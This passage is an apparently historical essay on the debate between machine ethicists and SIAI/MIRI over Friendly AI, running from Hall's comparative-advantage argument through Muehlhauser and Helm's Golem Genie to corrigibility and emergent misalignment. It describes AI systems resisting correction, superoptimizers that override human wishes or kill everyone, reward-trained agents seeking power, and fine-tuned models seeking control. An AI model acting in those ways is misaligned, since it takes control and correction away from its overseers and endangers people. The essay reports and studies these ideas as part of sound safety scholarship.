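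His other chapter, "Ethics for Self-Improving Machines", is about the subject that most concerned SIAI. In "The Age of Virtuous Machines", a chapter of his earlier book *Beyond AI*, Hall had named both SIAI and Yudkowsky and argued against a hard takeoff. He reasoned that the first AI able to do computer science would add one more scientist to a field already trying to improve AI. He expected about ten years to pass between the first general, self-improving AIs and ones significantly more capable than people, and he did not think any one group would control the process.

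Hall also gave reasons to expect the machines to behave well. One was the economic law of comparative advantage, by which even a machine that is better at everything gains by trading with people. Suppose you can make eight widgets or four doohickeys an hour, and your neighbour Joe can make one of either. In an eight-hour day you make 64 widgets and he makes eight doohickeys. You trade him 12 widgets for his eight doohickeys and have 52 widgets left. Making the 52 widgets and eight doohickeys yourself would have taken eight and a half hours.

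The arithmetic is right, but it compares trading with Joe only to leaving him alone. A machine strong enough to take over his workshop might gain more by doing so. Hall himself supplies the premise for this objection when he points out that two agents with different goals will each prefer to control a resource that both can use, even if both seek the good of humanity. He also worried that large differences in ability between AIs could weaken the evolutionary pressure to cooperate.

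Eric Dietrich, a philosopher at Binghamton University, was more hopeful about machines than about people. In *Homo Sapiens 2.0* (2011), the last chapter of the volume, he argues that people get better at being moral but probably cannot become moral enough for all life on Earth to flourish. He had gone further in an earlier paper, *After the Humans are Gone*, where he wrote that the best thing for humans and other life would be to develop intelligent machines "and then usher in our own extinction". SIAI's work on Friendly AI was meant to prevent roughly that outcome.

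The Andersons had drawn a milder lesson from Dietrich's work. In 2007 they considered the fear that a machine might start out ethical and later put its own interests first. They suspected this fear came from experience with people, who may have evolved to be selfish, and thought designers could build machines without that selfishness. Hall's point about resources suggests this would not be enough, since a machine with no selfish instincts can still compete with people for whatever its goals require.

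SIAI had no chapter in the volume, and the editors' general introduction mentions neither the institute nor Yudkowsky.

### The argument on LessWrong

Luke Muehlhauser, who became SIAI's executive director later in 2011, said in March that SIAI was "talking a different language" from the machine ethicists and had not explained why their proposals would fail. Vladimir Nesov, a regular contributor to LessWrong, replied that most of the field was working on a different problem.

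The reminder robot mostly supports Nesov. It chooses among a few actions, and its designers decided beforehand how to score them. A far more capable machine could find others, such as dissolving the pill in the patient's tea, which would prevent the harm and secure the benefit. Whether the learned rule permits this depends on how badly it violates her autonomy, and nobody has scored that, because the 18 cases contain only two actions. The machine would have to score the new action itself, which the Andersons' method does not teach it to do.

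Still, Muehlhauser complained that SIAI had not made arguments like this one. Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton had begun to in 2009, but they had little room in six pages to go through the field's designs one by one.

Scott Alexander, a blogger, read several of the machine ethics papers and found them unhelpful. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, brought up how much work it takes to rebut a literature that one thinks is mistaken. SIAI was a small institute, and time spent on other people's designs left less for its own problem. But if it didn't respond, a philosopher who came across SIAI for the first time couldn't tell whether it had good answers to the literature or hadn't read it.

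### The handbook chapter

Yudkowsky did write for that philosopher in 2011, with Nick Bostrom, the director of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2011), a draft for a Cambridge handbook, begins with a problem any machine ethicist would recognise. A bank's program approves fewer and fewer black applicants for mortgages, although the bank has hidden their race from it. The program may be using their addresses instead, but if it is a complicated neural network, it may be impossible to find out.

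Bostrom and Yudkowsky then turn to AI that can work in many domains. The designer of a toaster imagines bread going into it and makes that safe, but it may catch fire if somebody puts in a cloth. The programmers of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could not specify its moves in advance, because it would then have played no better than they did. They could only be confident that its moves would tend to lead to winning positions. Bostrom and Yudkowsky conclude that people will have to verify what a general AI is trying to do, since they can't check its behaviour in every situation.

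Wallach and Allen had concluded from the same unpredictability that a machine needs some moral judgement of its own. Bostrom and Yudkowsky also ask whether that judgement will survive when the machine rewrites itself, and they think it could. Gandhi did not want to kill anyone, so he would have refused a pill that made him want to, because he could foresee what he would do after taking it. An AI that understands its own design has the same kind of reason to keep its present goals.

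But an AI would keep bad goals just as firmly. Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine that Archimedes had built a lasting artificial mind with the ethics of ancient Greece, which accepted slavery. The example also shows a weakness in the Andersons' method. If their program had learned from cases on which Greek ethicists agreed, it would have found a Greek rule and scored just as well on the remaining cases. The Andersons expected ethical theory to improve and wanted their systems to allow for updates, which is a good reply as long as people can still update the machine.

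Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe "the ultimate challenge of machine ethics" as building an AI that becomes more ethical than its makers. They give the field a new task in its own vocabulary without discussing its existing work in detail. *Moral Machines*, which they recommend as further reading, is the only machine ethics work in their references.

### 150 years or ten

Muehlhauser was writing a book, *Ethics and Superintelligence*, to address philosophers at greater length. He wrote it in the style of academic philosophy and posted parts of it on LessWrong for criticism. The second part, *BOOK DRAFT*, takes up the philosopher David Chalmers's argument that AI of at least human level will arrive before long, followed soon by AI more intelligent than any human, and soon after that by superintelligence. Each step holds unless something prevents it, such as a global disaster, a loss of interest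 or a deliberate ban.

Muehlhauser defined "before long" as within 150 years and "soon after" as within 20, so superintelligence would arrive within 190 years, which he rounded up to two centuries. One reader asked where the 150 came from, and whether it was just long enough to sound conservative. The draft gives no derivation for the figure. Muehlhauser replied to the machine ethicists' own proposals in a 2012 chapter written with Louie Helm.

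*The New York Times* published Allen's essay on Christmas Day 2011. Allen was sceptical about the singularity and thought its believers assumed too much, in particular that intelligence is fundamentally a matter of computation. He wrote that "friendly A.I." would require "considerable scientific progress on a number of fronts". SIAI would hardly have disputed that, since Yudkowsky had warned in 2004 that the technical problems behind his own proposal might be impossible to solve. Allen also wrote that the optimists among the believers expected the machines to be essentially friendly. Some did, but SIAI's whole programme assumed that friendliness would take deliberate work.

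In the discussion afterwards, Allen said he was trying to look only five to ten years ahead. He was confident that no machine in that period would be a full moral agent, or one that people should hesitate to switch off. Muehlhauser allowed 150 years for Chalmers's first step alone, so both men could have been right about the dates. Their main disagreement was over computation. If Allen was right to doubt it, Chalmers's first step might fail however long one waited.

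Allen defended his focus on the near future with an anecdote. He had been at a meeting where ethicists regretted having missed the problems raised by implanting many embryos at once, which had led to the birth of octuplets in the United States. They had been busy with human cloning, which was still science fiction. He agreed that people should think about both the near and the distant future, and said he was trying to redress the balance. His warning is fair, but ethicists who put off thinking about cloning could catch up after the first clone, while SIAI feared that the first superintelligence would leave no time to catch up.

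## Criticism and reply in print, 2012–2013, and what followed

Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton criticized machine ethics in a six-page paper in 2009. SIAI's fullest critique was *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), in which Muehlhauser and Helm asked what would happen if a machine that nobody could stop acted on moral theories that philosophers and machine ethicists had defended.

Muehlhauser and Helm first replaced the word "superintelligence" with "machine superoptimizer", because people associate intelligence with other good traits. J. Storrs Hall, for instance, had suggested that machines might be more moral than people, partly because human criminality falls as IQ rises. Muehlhauser and Helm answered that IQ has little to do with machine intelligence. They used "machine superoptimizer" to mean a machine that is very good at achieving its goals, whatever those are. If its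 goal is to make paperclips, its ability is no reason to expect it ever to decide it has made enough.

### The Golem Genie

Muehlhauser and Helm describe a thought experiment about an unstoppable genie, which they call the Golem Genie after the creature of Jewish folklore that in some stories does exactly what people tell it. The genie announces that it will return in fifty years, when you must give it a consistent set of moral principles to enforce throughout the universe until the end of time. If you have nothing ready, it will adopt the first coherent moral theory that anyone states to it.

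They give the genie two properties that they also expect a superoptimizer to have. "Superpower" means it can reshape the world by methods nobody would expect. "Literalness" means it recognises only precise specifications and has no common sense to fill the gaps.

Suppose a machine's designers tell it to maximise human pleasure. Neuroscientists describe pleasure as a "gloss" that certain brain regions add to a sensation. The machine could use drugs or surgery to add as much gloss as possible to one experience that is easy to provide, such as lying still on the ground. If the designers define pleasure more broadly, as any reward signal, the machine could build trillions of tiny minds and set each one's signal to the highest possible number. A machine told to minimise human suffering would probably kill everyone painlessly.

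Satisfying people's desires is less safe than it sounds, because people have inconsistent desires, and one person's desires can conflict with another's. If two chess players both want to win the same match, the machine can satisfy only one of them. It could satisfy both by rewiring them to want nothing except to lie on the ground.

Fixed rules can conflict or fail to cover a situation. Even a single rule against harming humans gives no answer when every option, including doing nothing, harms somebody. If the rule is not one of a superoptimizer's goals, it is an obstacle to them, and the machine could delete it or build another machine without it. To make the rule a goal, the designers would have to define "harm" and "human", which is as hard as defining pleasure.

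Most of these disasters depend on superpower. A care robot with orders to maximise pleasure can't operate on anybody's brain, and would probably do something harmless, such as playing music. The conflicts between rules, however, arise in weak machines too. Machine ethicists already knew this, and Muehlhauser and Helm cite Wallach and Allen's book for the example about harm.

Literalness is harder to assess. Yampolskiy (2012) stated the puzzle in *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?*: "Superintelligent machines are feared to be too dumb to possess commonsense." A machine that can outwit humanity could presumably work out what people meant by "pleasure". The argument still holds if the machine understands what they meant but has no goal of acting on it. Muehlhauser and Helm seem to have this in mind when they write that a superoptimizer need not be open to moral argument.

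But this version also assumes that the designers have given the machine an explicit goal that leaves something out. In their footnotes, Muehlhauser and Helm limit themselves to a future AI with a utility function, a formula that assigns a value to each state of the world. They set aside the reinforcement learners of their day and machines based on the human brain. The genie also never lets anyone change the principles. This matters as much as its power, because if people could still correct the machine, they could repair a bad theory.

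Muehlhauser and Helm acknowledge that they can't show every theory fails. For lack of space, they leave out virtue ethics, which Wallach and Allen had recommended, and the prima facie duties behind the Andersons' robot. They invite readers to run the test on these theories themselves.

### The tank story

They do discuss learning from cases, the approach of Bruce McLaren and Marcello Guarini. A machine might learn a pattern that the training cases and the test cases share by coincidence. A superintelligent machine would also create situations unlike any of the cases it learned from.

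Their example is a neural network that the US army supposedly trained to spot tanks in a forest. It did well even on photographs it had not seen, but then failed on a later set. Someone finally noticed that the original pictures with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

The tank story is probably untrue. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many versions, none of which leads back to an original report. Depending on the version, the network detects clouds, the time of day or how a laboratory developed the film. The closest real project, at Philco-Ford in the early 1960s, looked for tanks in aerial photographs. It worked well enough that the army classified the final reports.

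Muehlhauser and Helm cite a 1992 paper in which Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus introduce the tank story as a "legend". Muehlhauser and Helm's quotation, however, matches the wording of a book that Hubert Dreyfus published the same year. Jeff Kaufman compared the two texts in *Detecting Tanks* and noticed that the book leaves out the warning that the story is a legend. Yudkowsky had been more careful in 2008, when he called the story a parable that "might or might not be fact".

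The point about coincidental patterns doesn't depend on the tank example. Guarini's network could pick up a sex bias from its training cases, which was a better example because it was real, concerned moral judgement, and came from the field Muehlhauser and Helm were criticising.

They conclude that "goal system designs must be explicit to be safe", and cite the 2005 symposium paper in which Arkoudas, Bringsjord and Bello proposed using proofs to show that a robot's actions were permissible. SIAI agreed on this point with the logicians in machine ethics, against those who preferred learning-based approaches.

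### Extrapolating values

If goals must be explicit, somebody has to state what people value, and Muehlhauser and Helm doubt that people can do so. They describe an experiment in which men looked at photographs of two women, chose the woman they found more attractive, and then explained their choice. Sometimes the experimenters secretly swapped the photographs before the men explained. Few of the men noticed, and some who had chosen a solemn-looking woman said they had chosen her for her smile, which belonged to the woman they had rejected.

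Muehlhauser and Helm therefore recommend extrapolating people's values, as in Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. If Mary wants cake but wishes she didn't, her extrapolated values might not include cake. This approach allows for moral progress, and the extrapolated values might be simpler and more consistent than people's current ones.

They also suggest starting with how the human brain values things. It seems to use several systems. One plans deliberately, while another repeats whatever worked before, even when the situation has changed. If the planning system is more consistent, researchers might be able to extract a utility function from it and treat some of people's inconsistent choices as interference from the other systems.

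Muehlhauser and Helm list many unsolved problems. They don't know which method of extrapolation to use, whose values to include, or how far different people's values would converge. The calculation might be too large to finish, or might do unacceptable harm while it ran. The machine might lose the values as it improved itself. One reader of *Draft of Muehlhauser & Helm, 'The Singularity and Machine Ethics'*, which Muehlhauser posted on LessWrong for feedback, found that the paper described the problem at length but offered few solutions.

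The list doesn't mention that a program extracting values from brain activity and behaviour would have to generalise from examples, so it could pick up coincidental patterns, just as a program that learns from moral cases could. Asking for explicit goals does not avoid this problem if researchers have to learn the goals from data.

### Safety engineering

Muehlhauser and Helm still called their proposal machine ethics. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, rejected the name and much of the project. In *Artificial intelligence safety engineering: Why machine ethics is a wrong approach*, a 2011 conference paper that Springer printed in 2013, he called it misguided to let machines make ethical decisions or have rights.

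Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox, a research associate at SIAI, expanded the paper into *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*. They complain that the rapid growth of machine ethics has brought no real progress, and that most papers only argue over which existing school of ethics to put into machines, whether Kantian, utilitarian or some other. They don't support this by examining any of the working programs, and at least the Andersons' robot is a counterexample to "only argue".

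Their objection to the Moral Turing Test is better. A machine could pass it by predicting how people answer moral questions, which would show nothing about whether it was motivated to act on the answers. They also want machines that are stable and safe, preferably with a mathematical proof, rather than what Moor called full ethical agents, which deliberate and may remain uncertain.

The economist Robin Hanson had argued that people need only share a system of law with robots, whatever the robots want. Yampolskiy and Fox accept that law and trade may be enough while machines have roughly human abilities and perhaps human-like minds. But they reply that a far more powerful machine could escape punishment and would need nothing people could offer in trade. Accepting Hanson's view for the weaker machines concedes a good deal to machine ethicists, who were mostly concerned with machines at or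 below roughly human level.

Their "grand challenge" for such machines is a safety mechanism that still works after thousands of generations of self-improvement. Ideally, each version of the AI would prove that its next upgrade is safe. They admit that this may be impossible. If version 1 must approve version 2, which will act on whatever it proves, version 1 has to establish that whatever version 2 proves is true. When both use the same formal system, Löb's theorem is an obstacle, because a consistent formal system cannot prove in general that it is sound. A single bug or hardware fault could also invalidate the guarantee.

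Until someone meets the challenge, Yampolskiy and Fox want review boards, like those for medical research, to examine AI projects. Mail-sorting software could go ahead, but the boards could restrict or ban work towards general AI.

Even a perfect proof would only show that a machine has some stated property. Yampolskiy and Fox want that property to include the pursuit of everything humans value, so someone still has to specify what humans value. People could use safety engineering to check whether a machine will keep its goals, but they would still need something like machine ethics to choose those goals.

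### The machine ethicists' side

Allen and Wallach replied to the charge of neglecting Friendly AI in their chapter for *Robot Ethics*, a 2012 collection from MIT Press. They wrote that machine ethicists worked with the cautious forecasts of computer scientists and engineers, while "singularitarians", with SIAI as the main example, expected human-like and superhuman systems in the near future.

They thought SIAI's work on stable goal systems would clearly be valuable for artificial moral agents if it succeeded, but they didn't know whether it would or what else had to happen first. They compared it to machine learning, which everyone agreed would help machines acquire moral skills, although discussing its use was speculative until better methods existed. They also saw more projects that could bring the two communities together, and encouraged this.

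The reply is friendly and fair about the tools, but it discusses timing less. If SIAI was right that there would be no time later, the fact that the work was still speculative was a reason to do more of it.

The philosopher Steve Torrance went further in 2012, writing that the literature on the singularity perhaps did a service by drawing attention to how autonomous AI could become. He cited Yudkowsky and concluded that this prospect made work in machine ethics to bring about "friendly AI" more urgent. He evidently regarded Friendly AI as a task for his own field.

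Both sides also contributed to one book, *Singularity Hypotheses*. James Moor, who had devised the four kinds of ethical agent, co-edited it, and Muehlhauser and Helm wrote one of its chapters. Moor also co-wrote the overview (Eden, Steinhart and colleagues, 2012), which introduced the idea that accelerating technology might radically change civilisation. The table of contents lists comments on several chapters, including one by Allen on Yudkowsky's "Friendly Artificial Intelligence" and one by Jordi Vallverdú on the chapter about machine ethics.

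Muehlhauser and Helm cited more than a dozen works of machine ethics, mostly in a phrase each. SIAI's 2012 bibliography of writing on AI risk included a work on machine ethics only if it discussed AI as a threat to humanity's existence, which excluded most of the field. It listed Wallach and Allen's book and Hall's 2011 chapter, but not the Andersons' papers. The rule was reasonable for a bibliography on that subject, but a newcomer who relied on the list would have missed most attempts to build an ethical machine.

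In a later survey of the risks, Kaj Sotala and Yampolskiy wrote that "two separate communities" had been studying automated moral decision-making. They left out machine ethics papers that seemed too focused on narrow systems, much as the bibliography had.

### After 2013

In October 2014 MIRI (formerly SIAI) announced a paper on corrigibility, which MIRI's *New paper* (2014) called a new problem area in Friendly AI research. An AI is "corrigible" if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it, even though rational agents by default have reasons to resist. Moor had relied on repairing machines that behave badly, and corrigibility makes a powerful machine repairable.

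Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) brought this problem to an AAAI workshop in Austin, Texas, in January 2015 with their paper *Corrigibility*. AAAI's list of the workshop's papers, *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics*, also includes one on verifiably ethical robots and one on a "case-supported principle-based paradigm", the kind of method the Andersons used. Ten years earlier, the organisers of an AAAI symposium had rejected Hibbard's paper on superintelligence. But AAAI's list for a symposium the next year, *Ethical and Moral Considerations in Non-Human Agents* (2016), has 14 papers, none of them by the four people who wrote *Corrigibility*.

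Researchers now usually call the problem of giving AI the right goals "alignment". According to *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (2025), machine ethics and alignment developed "along largely independent trajectories" for two decades, with some recent convergence. In the 2025 position paper *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?*, Vishwanath and Slavkovik find that machine ethicists try to build ethical theories into AI, while alignment researchers look for values that people share. They think neither field is closer to securing ethical behaviour.

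People still disagree about whether the fields have the same aim. According to *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026), a machine aligned with human values would count as an artificial moral agent by the standards of machine ethics. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) rejects artificial moral agents as a solution to alignment, partly because their values might differ from ours. The disagreement is partly about terminology, since *Acceptable Misalignment* uses "artificial moral agent" to mean a "genuinely moral being", which is closer to Moor's full ethical agent.

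Language models have weakened one reading of the literalness argument, because they can discuss harm sensibly without being given a precise definition of it. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) cites evidence that AI models can recognise moral judgements, but also that agents trained to maximise reward can start to seek power. A machine can therefore know what people consider wrong and do it anyway, as the stronger reading requires.

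The worry about wrong generalisation has held up better. In "emergent misalignment", a model trained further on one narrow task starts to misbehave in unrelated areas. This differs from the tank story, in which the network supposedly learned something irrelevant, because these models learn far more than their trainers meant to teach. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), models trained on insecure computer code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice give harmful recommendations. Researchers still disagree about why the effects of the training spread so widely.

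*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026), a study of 14 models, offers a closer parallel to the tank story. It tests "features", patterns of activity inside a model, that seemed to represent morality. These features responded almost as strongly to a sentence about a harvest after steady rain as to a moral one, as long as the sentence ended in the word "morally". Without that word, they did not respond to moral content either. The problem may be how researchers select features, since a smaller set, chosen by comparing moral content with other norms, did respond more strongly to moral content. Researchers who try to extract human values from brain activity, as Muehlhauser and Helm proposed, could make a similar mistake.
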